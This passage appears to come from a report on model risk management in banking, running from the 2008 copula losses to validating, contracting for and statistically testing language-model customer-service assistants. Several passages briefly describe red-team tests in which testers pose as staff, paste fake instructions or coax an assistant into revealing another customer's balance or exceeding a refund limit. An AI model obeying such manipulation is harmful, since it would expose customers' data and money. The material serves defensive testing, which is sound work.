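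Other large firms had the same problem as UBS. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a review of eleven large firms by regulators from five countries, found that some had kept super senior holdings that were far riskier than they understood. The firms that did better used several measures of risk and could change their assumptions quickly. The regulators finished the review before the worst of the crisis in autumn 2008, so it cannot show which practices held up best in the end.

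### Was the formula to blame?

The journalist Felix Salmon gave the best-known answer in *Recipe for Disaster*, published in Wired magazine in February 2009. Salmon (2009) argued that Li's formula made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits, and that it was instrumental in the losses that followed.

MacKenzie and Spears, however, found that some users of the Gaussian copula were already critical of it before the 2008 crisis. They drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the specialists who build financial models. They spoke to eight of the quants before the crisis, when nobody yet had a reason to avoid blame. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the copula, and four were critical. Even the fifth, the most junior, accepted that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

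If the formula were right, a single correlation should explain the market prices of every tranche in a CDO. The quants' main complaint was that it never did, and that they always had to put in a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones. One of them said the formula was not a model at all but "an elaborate interpolation".

They kept using the standard model because everyone else did. Traders' bonuses depended on counting the expected profit from a ten-year deal immediately, and accountants were much more willing to allow this if the figure came from that model. Risk controllers also used it to judge whether a trade was properly hedged, so a trader who hedged with a better model could look reckless. Even J.P. Morgan, whose quants had developed the version that became standard, adopted it internally only a year later, after other banks had done so.

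These traders mostly dealt in CDOs built from company debt. Banks lost billions on these, but not enough to ruin them. The ruinous losses came from CDOs built from mortgage securities, about $34 billion at Citigroup and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch. Many banks did little analysis of these beyond checking that they would get the desired rating, which they could do in advance because anyone could download S&P's rating software. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. High yields usually mean high risk, so these programs in effect searched for risks that the rating models did not capture.

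The agencies had reason not to look too closely, because the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), describes a 2004 email in which S&P managers planned to discuss changing their criteria for CDOs because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals". In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, someone emailed its managers to ask whether a fall in market share from over 98% to 94% was cause for concern.

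In its own account, UBS criticised pay that rewarded short-term profits, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses. Those responsible for the super senior holdings apparently thought the holdings were safe. Both findings can be true, because pay can influence which risks people examine without anyone deciding to cause harm.

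Incentives and misuse seem to have mattered more than the formula. As the earlier table shows, the formula gives an alarming answer if the modeller enters a 10% chance of default, but people had strong reasons to prefer inputs that gave a comforting one. The formula was still part of the problem, because it reduced the behaviour of an entire housing market to one number that hardly anyone could estimate.

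### What replaces theory for a language model

The validator of a credit-default model can start from an idea of why people fail to repay loans, but there is no comparable theory for a language model. Its developers know how they trained it, but they cannot work out from the design what a bank's customer-service assistant will tell someone about a disputed card payment. Providers also disclose little about their training data, so the validator cannot check it for missing years, as they could with loan records.

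The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance says that reviewing a model's theory is not always practical. For some models, it suggests interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models instead. The guidance does not cover generative AI, but these are the obvious substitutes for a bank to consider there too.

Interpretability measures aim to show how a model arrived at an output. For a machine-learning credit score, they might show that two missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 40 points. In a language model, researchers can look for patterns in the internal calculations that correspond to a concept, such as a refund. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the reply changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the pattern affects the model's replies to the prompts they tried.

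These methods support only narrow conclusions. They explain part of the calculation, and a pattern researchers have labelled "refund" may also respond to things they have not tested. Failing to find a harmful pattern does not show that none exists. A validator could therefore use the results to investigate a particular fault, but not to certify that the assistant will never invent a fee. Most banks could not do the work themselves because it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers seldom give.

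A validator should give little weight to an assistant's explanation of why it gave an answer. The explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

A cruder method is more useful to a bank and needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose the designers claim that the assistant takes its figures from the current fee schedule. The validator changes the overdraft fee in a test copy from $30 to $35 and asks 200 questions about it. If 188 replies give $35 and 12 still give $30, the old figure must be coming from somewhere else, perhaps another document or the model's training. The designers' claim is wrong in 6% of these cases, which gives them a specific fault to trace.

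Benchmarking works well for credit models. A bank can run a new model and an older one on the same applicants and investigate the cases where their results differ most. It can do the same with two language models. If one model's output gives a customer 60 days to dispute a payment and the other's gives 90, at least one of them is wrong.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence because their errors may not be independent, the same problem that mattered in 2008. If two models each answer 5% of questions wrongly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 25 questions in 10,000. If they make exactly the same errors, both will be wrong on 500. Different providers train their models on much of the same public text, so some shared errors are likely. A bank that assumes independence will be too confident in the answers on which the models agree.

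Comparing the assistant with something other than a language model would often be more useful. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, argues that the standard should be performing as well as people in similar roles, provided the bank can measure this. A bank could give experienced staff the same 500 questions and have both sets of replies graded without telling the graders which is which. It could also test a plain search page that displays the relevant part of the fee schedule. If customers find the right fee there just as often, the language model may not be worth its extra risk.

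### What a bank can still review

Breeden, who runs an analytics company and heads an association of model risk managers, recommends that banks document their own prompts, the data they use to adapt a model and the changes they make after training, rather than try to audit the provider's model. Many of a deployment's faults are in the parts the bank designed, which validators can read line by line.

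The review can begin with the purpose recorded in the inventory, "answering existing customers' questions about fees, cards and disputed payments". That purpose excludes investment advice, so the validator can check whether anything in the design prevents the assistant from giving it.

Prompts can contain contradictions that are easy to miss when several departments contribute to them. A prompt might require the assistant to resolve every problem in the first conversation, but also to pass disputes over $500 to staff. If a customer disputes $800, these instructions conflict, and the designers may not know which one the assistant will follow. The validator should ask them to settle the conflict in the prompt, then test whether the assistant complies.

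Many assistants search a store of approved documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Breeden thinks these systems suit traditional validation better than general language models do, though they cost more to build and the bank needs suitable documents of its own. For each document, the validator can ask who keeps it current and what happens if the store contains two versions of it.

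Relying on documents also makes errors correlated. If the bank raises its overdraft fee and nobody updates the fee schedule, every answer about that fee will be wrong until someone notices. If 3% of the month's million conversations concern the fee, that is 30,000 wrong answers, compared with the 1,000 expected across all million conversations at an average error rate of one in a thousand. An average measured while the documents were correct could not be used to predict this, much as default rates from years of rising house prices could not be used to predict the defaults of 2008.

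For tools, the validator needs to know which restrictions the software enforces and which appear only in the prompt. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50, the assistant cannot exceed that limit. If the limit is only an instruction in the prompt, the assistant will probably follow it most of the time, but a persistent customer may persuade it to issue a larger refund.

The last part of the design is the fallback, which is what the bank will do if it has to switch the assistant off. Breeden wants it to be ready as quickly as an emergency would require. Staff who would take over need to be trained and available, and a replacement model should already be running and monitored alongside the first. A million conversations a month is about 33,000 a day. If one employee can handle 50 a day, the bank would need roughly 670 people at short notice. A bank that has cut its call centre to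 100 people could not replace the assistant with staff, and its managers would be very reluctant to switch it off even if it were giving customers wrong answers.

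## Using a model that someone else built

Banks were buying models from other companies long before language models existed. Many small lenders, for example, use a credit score whose formula the vendor keeps secret, but they still have to find out whether the score works for their own borrowers. A bank that builds its customer-service assistant on a provider's language model has the same problem, but with less evidence. Many other banks may depend on the same model, which creates a risk that no single bank can see.

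### Validating a model without seeing the code

A validator usually begins by asking the vendor how it developed the model. For a credit score, the validator wants to know which loans and years the data cover, how the score performed on loans that weren't used to build it, and for which borrowers it works badly. A bank in a ski resort should worry if the vendor's data include hardly any seasonal workers.

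The validator then tests the score on the bank's own records, which doesn't require the formula. Suppose the vendor states that 1% of borrowers who score above 700 default within a year. If the bank has had 6,000 such borrowers, about 60 should have defaulted, and chance alone would rarely move that number outside 45 to 75. If 120 defaulted, the score understates the risk of this bank's customers. If the score still ranks those customers correctly by risk, the bank could keep using it for approvals but would need its own default rates to set prices.

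After approval, the bank keeps comparing the score with actual defaults and plans for the possibility that the vendor will stop supporting the model. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to have a contingency plan for this and keep as much knowledge of the model in-house as possible.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies shortened this advice in 2026. They acknowledged that banks "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology", but wrote that the principles of model risk management still apply. They call validation of vendor products, by the bank or an outside party, an important element of model risk management. Sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring whether it is "accurate, remain[s] fit for purpose, and continue[s] to be reliable". A bank that customises the model should document and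 justify its adjustments. The agencies left out the advice on losing a vendor. Copying that omission for language models seems a mistake, since providers often retire them within about two years.

A bank can follow the same steps with a language model. Testing on its own data is fairly easy, because the bank can grade the model's replies to 500 real customer questions. Monitoring outcomes is harder, since a wrong answer about a fee does not show up in the records as a loan default does. Getting development evidence is the hardest step.

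### What providers disclose

The main development evidence for a language model is its system card, a report that the provider publishes with a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude 4, both from 2025, report tests of dangerous capabilities, of resistance to users who try to get around the model's safeguards, and of how often the model misleads people. These results can help a bank choose between models. But both companies described their training data only in general terms, such as public web pages and data obtained from other companies. A bank also couldn't learn from either card how often the model would misstate the bank's overdraft fee, because that depends partly on the bank's own documents and prompts.

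Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model. In late 2025, OpenAI prohibited customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. Anthropic required businesses to have a qualified person review consumer-facing output on matters such as loan approvals, and to disclose their use of AI to consumers. A bank's assistant that explains fees would probably comply with both policies. If the bank later let the assistant decide who gets an overdraft, the bank could break its agreement with the provider as well as its own rules.

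Providers also publish retirement notices. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw GPT-4.5, then available to developers as a preview, and did so three months later.

Providers rarely publish details of changes to the software that runs the model, or the problems other customers have reported. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, surveyed firms about such gaps in 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24% of respondents said they knew their third-party AI systems in depth, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. The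 most common governance difficulty, which 54% reported, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

### Hosted or in-house

A bank can use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's or cloud company's computers, and either accept new versions as they arrive or stay on a fixed version. It can instead use computers it controls to run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produced). The choice affects what the bank can test and how long the test results remain useful.

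| Choice | What the bank can test | What it cannot test | What can change without the bank's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, latest version | Replies to its own questions | Training data, internal calculations, the provider's computers | The model and the software that runs it |
| Hosted, fixed version | The same, with repeat tests on the same model until it is retired | The same | The software that runs the model |
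| Open-weight, in-house | Replies, internal calculations and the effect of further training | Training data, unless the developer publishes them | Nothing in the model or its software |

Always using the latest version takes the least work, since the bank gets improvements and security fixes automatically. This may suit an internal tool for drafting emails. For the assistant that answers customers, however, a validation report from March may describe a model that customers no longer use in April. The newer version may be better on average but worse at answering questions about disputed payments.

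Using a fixed version largely solves this problem. If the share of wrong answers rises from 1% to 3%, the bank can look first at its own prompts and documents, because the model should be the same. The provider will eventually retire that version, though, and the service can change even before then. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three faults in the systems running its models had lowered the quality of some replies over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault sent about 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Customers were still requesting the same version, and Anthropic's tests had not caught the decline. A bank therefore needs to repeat some of its tests even when the version number stays the same.

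An open-weight model gives the bank the most control. No provider can retire the bank's copy, customer data can stay on the bank's computers, and researchers can examine the internal calculations. But the bank also takes on work that the provider would otherwise do. It has to buy or rent enough computing power for a million conversations a month, protect the system against attack, install and test any safety filters, and have its own staff fix problems, including at night.

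The best open-weight models also trail the best hosted ones in performance. For questions about card fees, a somewhat weaker model may be good enough, and the bank can test this by giving both models the same questions. The model's origin could be a larger obstacle. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators have been asking banks whether they deploy Chinese-developed technology. Running such a model in-house avoids sending customer data to its developer, but the bank still would not know whether training left a hidden fault.

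The trade association techUK argues that British finance does not need to own its technology to control it, as long as firms have capability and a choice of suppliers. techUK's members include companies that sell such technology, but the argument is reasonable. A bank with only two people who understand language models would probably control a hosted model better than one it ran itself. A hosted model with a fixed version seems the best choice for most banks' customer-service assistants. A large bank could also keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, even if its answers are worse.

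### What to secure in the contract

A bank that cannot inspect a model has to get more of its information through the contract. The most important term is probably notice of changes. Suppose the bank needs six weeks to test a replacement model, two to correct its prompts and two for approval. That is 70 days, so a provider that gives 60 days' notice leaves the bank ten days short. The bank would have to switch before finishing its checks, or take the assistant offline. The contract should give it more time, and should cover changes to safety filters and other software as well as to the model. (What the bank does with the notice is a matter for its change procedures.)

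The bank should keep its own logs of prompts and replies, but it also needs the provider to record which model version produced each reply and whether a filter altered it. Otherwise the bank may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer came from its documents or from the provider's systems.

Incident reports should cover poor answers as well as outages, and give the times affected. Suppose a bank's customers have a million conversations with a model each month, and a fault spoils 2% of replies for three days. About 2,000 customers receive a bad answer. If the report gives the dates, the bank can look for those customers in roughly 100,000 conversations instead of searching the full million.

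The contract should give the bank the right to test the assistant with prompts that look like an attack, and say whom the bank must warn beforehand. Testers have to send such prompts to find out whether a customer could trick the assistant into issuing a refund, and the provider's security systems may respond by suspending the account.

Many banks will buy the assistant from a software company that uses another company's model. The bank then has no direct contract with the model's provider, so it needs the software company to pass on notices and incident reports. The bank should also ask which backup model the software company uses.

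A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one will often have to accept the provider's standard contract. In September 2026, US agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers that would leave banks to work out more for themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal would omit the 2023 guidance's lists of factors for contract negotiation and monitoring. Banks would still be liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities on their behalf.

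Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other strengths make up for a supplier's refusal to share information or allow site visits. The agencies also mention consortiums in which banks assess suppliers together, which could help small banks most. Twenty small banks could share the cost of one thorough test of a language model instead of each paying for a superficial one, though each would still have to test its own prompts and documents. The 2023 guidance remains in place for now. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December.

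### One fault in many banks

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of losing their assistant for a day in any given month. If they use ten unrelated providers, the chance that all ten lose it in the same month is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If they all depend on one provider whose failure stops every assistant, the chance is 1%. Each bank's validators would correctly find a 1% risk in both cases, so someone would have to look at the ten banks together to see the danger.

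Sharing a provider also affects the banks' backup plans. If ten banks' assistants each handle 33,000 conversations a day, a shared failure means that 330,000 conversations a day have to be handled elsewhere. Each bank may have arranged to switch to the same second provider and tested the switch successfully when demand was low, but that provider may not have the capacity for all ten at once.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies use the term "aggregate risk" for dependencies among models and for shared assumptions, data or methods that could make several models fail together. They ask a bank to consider this risk across its own models, which is useful when, for example, fifty of its applications depend on one language model. Morrison Foerster notes that reports to management under the OCC's examiner framework may include such concentrations. But a bank cannot assess the same risk across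 other banks, because it does not know which models they have bought.

Supervisors have started to collect this information. In the UK survey, third parties supplied 39% of all reported AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. Forty percent of respondents rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and Wraight reports that this rises to 63% when they look one to three years ahead.

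These figures measure dependence on outside suppliers, which is not quite the same as concentration, because each firm could use a different supplier. The ten firms with the most AI systems also accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so a few heavy users have a large effect on the totals. The 2024 edition of the survey had a more direct measure of concentration, in which the three most commonly named model providers made up 44% of all those named.

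Shared failures have already happened. On 20 October 2025, a fault in an Amazon Web Services data centre region in Virginia disrupted companies around the world, including Lloyds Bank in Britain and the trading app Robinhood in the United States, for much of the day. Amazon traced the fault to an error in the automated system that manages the internet addresses of one of its databases.

Validators should worry more about faults like those Anthropic reported in 2025, which are harder to notice than an outage because the models kept replying while some of the replies got worse. If a similar fault made one answer in 500 wrong at fifty banks, each bank might receive a few extra complaints and blame its own documents. If each bank handled a million conversations a month, together they would give 100,000 wrong answers a month.

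### Should supervisors examine the providers?

Direct examination would let supervisors look for such faults at their source. Britain and the European Union have begun to do this with large technology suppliers. British regulators were due to start overseeing four cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as "critical third parties" in July 2026. The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

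The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets supervisors request information from critical suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. EU authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, but officials said in December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). They have set no timetable.

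US regulators have traditionally held banks responsible for overseeing their suppliers, as Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) explains. Since 1962, they have also had the legal power to examine companies that perform certain services for banks. In September 2026 they proposed closer supervision of core providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the regulators complained about how little some of these companies tell banks. The American Bankers Association wants regulators to examine a wider range of suppliers, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

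The bankers have a good practical argument. If 500 banks each review the same five providers, they do 2,500 reviews, mostly asking the same questions and receiving the same documents. A supervisor could do just five reviews, with access that no small bank could negotiate. It could also compare incidents across banks and ask whether a provider has enough spare capacity for an emergency.

One objection is that examiners would examine the wrong things. British oversight of critical third parties is limited to resilience, roughly whether the service keeps running and recovers from disruption. An examiner could find a provider's data centres excellent without learning whether its model gives the right deadline for disputing a payment. Examining the quality of its answers would require different skills, and the results could be out of date after the next model release.

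Banks might also relax their own checks if they believed a supervisor had approved the provider. British and EU authorities have tried to prevent this by stating that firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers. Still, a busy bank could easily treat official oversight as a seal of approval, much as investors treated AAA ratings before 2008. AI companies have told EU officials that they are interested in joining the DORA regime, possibly because this would reassure customers.

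Someone also has to pay for examining providers. British regulators are consulting until January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If a new provider had to pay heavily for examinations, it might stay out of banking, which would make the concentration worse. Examining only providers that many banks depend on would reduce this problem.

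*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, in which regulators run software agents that collect anonymised data from many firms and look for signs of trouble across the industry. This could reveal a fault that causes only a few complaints at each bank. But the paper warns that finance depends on a limited set of vendor models, which leaves regulators' models open to attack as well. If the monitoring agents ran on the same language model as the banks' assistants, they might miss the errors they were meant to find.

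A simpler system would probably achieve much of the benefit. Providers could be required to report serious faults to supervisors, including declines in answer quality, and banks could report unexplained rises in errors in a common format. Supervisors would then have a reason to inspect a particular provider and would know what to look for. This would work only if banks measured their error rates well enough to notice a rise.

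## Testing before release

A bank can notice a rise in errors only if it knows how often its system gave wrong answers at the start. Developers of a credit score can measure this before release by running the score on old loans and looking up which borrowers defaulted. No such records exist for a customer-service assistant, so the bank has to collect questions, decide what counts as a wrong answer and pay someone to check the replies. The number of replies it can afford to check limits what it can honestly claim by calling the assistant "validated".

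### How banks test a credit model

Developers start by setting some data aside. With 20,000 past loans, they might fit the formula to 15,000 and keep the other 5,000 for an out-of-sample test. If the model predicts that 2% of those 5,000 borrowers will default, about 100 should have defaulted. If 104 did, chance could easily explain the difference. If 160 did, the formula probably reflects chance patterns in the first 15,000 loans that don't recur in the rest, a fault called overfitting.

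Since the 5,000 loans come from the same years as the rest, developers also test the formula on loans from a later period. For example, they might fit it to loans from 2018 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one input slightly and see how much the output changes. If a 1% rise in income lowered an applicant's score by 40 points, that would suggest a fault in the formula. *Revised Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the consultancy iason's summary of that year's US guidance, lists both out-of-sample testing and sensitivity analysis among the tests for developers.

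Stress tests use much larger changes to a model's inputs. Developers might raise unemployment from 4% to 10% and cut house prices by a quarter, then check whether the predicted losses are plausible. They can't compare the result with real outcomes, because the scenario is hypothetical, but a model that predicts almost no extra defaults needs more work.

### Defining failures and choosing questions

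One version of the assistant answers customers directly about fees and disputed payments but cannot issue refunds. The bank should define in writing what counts as a failure before anyone sees the replies, because graders who already want to release the assistant will find reasons to excuse a doubtful answer. Clumsy wording would be a minor failure, while a severe one could be any reply that might make a customer lose money or a legal right, such as one that gives the wrong fee or the wrong deadline for disputing a payment.

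The definition also has to cover unhelpful replies, because otherwise an assistant that told every customer to phone the call centre would get a perfect score. Breeden recommends choosing measures that the bank can keep using after release, so that later results can be compared with the test results.

The best source of questions is probably the bank's own chat records, with names and account numbers removed. Real customers write "why did u take 30 off me", while a project team tends to write "What is the overdraft fee?" A random sample of 3,000 past conversations would reflect a typical month, but it would contain few examples of rare topics. If 2% of conversations concern dispute deadlines, only about 60 of the 3,000 would. The bank could add several hundred more, report that topic separately, and give it its proper 2% weight in the overall figure. With a failure rate of 8% on deadlines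 and 0.5% on everything else, the overall rate is

0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.65%.

That average looks fairly good, although one customer in twelve who asks about a deadline gets a bad answer.

Hostile questions need their own test set. Testers might claim to be bank employees, paste in fake instructions, or try over ten messages to persuade the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. The average success rate is less useful for these tests because attackers can try again. If an attack works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The bank should therefore investigate every successful attack and, where possible, fix the weakness in software instead of adding another sentence to the prompt.

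The bank also has to test the assistant exactly as customers will use it. Breeden gives the example of asking a model to reason step by step. A tester might do this to see why an answer went wrong, but it changes the answers, so the results no longer describe the system customers will get. The same problem arises if a test leaves out the document store or stops after the first message when real conversations run to eight.

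### Asking the same question again

A single good reply doesn't show that the next customer will get one too, because replies depend partly on chance. How much they vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable next fragment of text, and higher settings make it more likely to pick less probable fragments. Even at zero, replies to the same prompt may not be identical every time.

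Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested this on three financial tasks. Five models answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, turned plain-language requests into database queries, and wrote short client summaries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in all, and counted outputs as consistent only if every character matched.

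| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 25% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

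In one of the three tasks, the software retrieves passages from long documents to answer questions about reports. This task is the most similar to a customer-service assistant's work, and most of the models gave their least repeatable answers on it. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work and should not use much larger ones for it.

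The evidence for that advice is thin. The study tested only one model of 120 billion parameters, so that model's result may reflect how the service ran it more than its size. With 16 runs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true consistency of about 81%. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores at temperature zero.

More importantly, they acknowledge that they measured repetition, not accuracy. A model scores 100% if it gives the wrong overdraft fee 16 times in identical words, and scores badly if it gives the right fee in 16 different sentences. The bank needs the fee and the deadline to stay the same, but it doesn't need the model to repeat its wording, because an auditor who wants to know what the assistant told a customer last March can read the log.

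The cause of the variation also affects how a bank should test. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. The lab traced this to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. Khatchadourian and Franco found no such effect when they sent up to 16 requests at once to the small Qwen model at temperature zero. Still, a bank that has tested a hosted model only when traffic is light should repeat part of the test when traffic is heavy.

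### Changing the wording

In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) propose treating each reply as one draw from a range of possible replies. The tester runs the same prompt many times, groups replies that mean the same thing, and records how often each group appears. The tester then changes the prompt and measures how much those frequencies change. The method resembles the sensitivity analysis of a credit model, and it works on hosted models because it needs only their replies.

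Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested a small Google model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The prompt described a borrower who earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. It also gave the classification rules, under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. This borrower's payments are 40% of income, so the correct answer is medium risk. They asked for the classification in five different wordings, 100 times each at three temperatures. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording, and every wrong answer classified the borrower as high risk. Telling the model to review the debt ratio before answering didn't help, and some attempts to clarify the task made the results worse.

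One wording asked for the classification first and an explanation underneath. In some replies, the model began with "High risk", worked out the 40% correctly and then changed its answer to medium. A grader who reads the whole reply would mark these as correct, but software that reads only the first line would record a high-risk borrower. The bank therefore has to grade the part of the reply it will use.

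Their second experiment asked for the best music album ever, which has no right answer but shows how easily an irrelevant detail can move the replies. At the lowest temperature, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs and *Abbey Road* in 10%. After the message "I am American", the shares were 36% and 64%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure such a change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the shares:

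½ × (|0.90 − 0.36| + |0.10 − 0.64|) = 0.54.

The measure runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. A bank could use it to check whether customers who mention their nationality or age get different dispute deadlines from those who don't. If the distance is above zero by more than chance can explain, the bank may be treating some of them unfairly.

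Testers need to group replies by the album they name, because 50 runs of one prompt produced 50 different texts but only five albums. The position of an instruction also mattered. When a separate, earlier message said that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the model still recommended it in 4% of runs at the two higher temperatures. It never did so in 300 runs when the same sentence appeared in the prompt with the question.

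These figures come from one small model, at temperatures as high as 2.0, which few banks would choose for customer service. A stronger model would probably classify the borrower correctly under every wording, but a bank can't assume this about its own assistant. If it has tried only one wording of each question, it has validated the assistant only for customers who use that wording. For each important question, the bank could collect ten wordings that customers have actually used and run each one several times.

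### How many tests are enough?

Imagine that the bank tests 300 conversations and finds no severe failures. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

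The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 300 tests produce no bad answers, the upper bound on the rate of bad answers is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad answers in a month with a million conversations.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
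| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

If a person needs three minutes to check a reply against the fee schedule, 300 replies take 15 hours and 3,000 take 150. Checking 300,000 would take 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of one employee's work, and the bank would have to repeat the work after a major change. So people alone can't show that a failure is as rare as 1 in 100,000. If a failure is serious enough that it must be that rare, the bank needs another protection, such as software that makes the action impossible.

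The rule extends to tests that find failures. The 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two, and about 14.4 with eight. A bank that finds eight failures in 3,000 conversations has an observed rate of 0.27% and an upper bound of 0.48%.

Repeated questions don't count in full. If a tester asks 300 questions ten times each, the result is 3,000 replies, but they aren't 3,000 independent tests. Where the assistant has the wrong document for a question, it will probably fail all ten times. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the formula

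effective tests = total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between replies to the same question. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 replies are worth 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545 independent tests, and a clean result gives a bound of 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Repeats are useful for finding answers that vary, but the bank learns more about the overall rate by asking new questions.

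Rare answers also take many runs to appear. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino increased one of their album tests from 50 runs to 300, the number of different albums rose from 7 to 11, while the shares of the common answers barely changed. A bank could reasonably use a small test to learn what the assistant usually says, but not the worst thing it might say.

All of this assumes that next month's customers will resemble the sample. If the bank launches a new card in May, a bound calculated from March conversations doesn't cover questions about that card.

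### Correcting a judge model

Banks can check many more replies with a judge model, a language model that grades the outputs of another system. Breeden recommends that people write specific statements that must be true of an acceptable reply, and that the judge check them one at a time. For the assistant, one might be "The reply gives the deadline that appears in the current card agreement." Breeden advises against broad questions, such as whether a message is ethical, because the judge may share the assistant's biases and will apply its own interpretation of the rule.

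Even then the judge will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. If the judge flags 6% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the true failure rate is

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%.

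In an example with 10,000 replies, about 345 are bad, and the judge flags 310 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,655 good ones, or about 290. In total it flags 600 replies, or 6%, and nearly half of those flags are false alarms.

To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade some of the same replies, and small errors in these two estimates can greatly change the estimated failure rate. If they check 300 good replies and the judge passes 291, its specificity is 97%, with a 95% interval from about 94.4% to 98.4%. When the judge flags 6% of replies, putting the two ends of that interval into the formula gives true failure rates of 0.5% and 5%, so the bank's assistant could be excellent or bad. Having people grade more good replies would narrow the range much more cheaply than running the judge on another 100,000 conversations.

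The correction can also produce a negative failure rate, which is impossible. This would happen with the same 6% if the specificity were 0.93, because the judge should then flag 7% of replies even if they are all good. A negative rate usually means that the replies used to measure the judge differ from those in the test. For example, the measurement may have used long, complicated conversations, while the test has mostly short ones.

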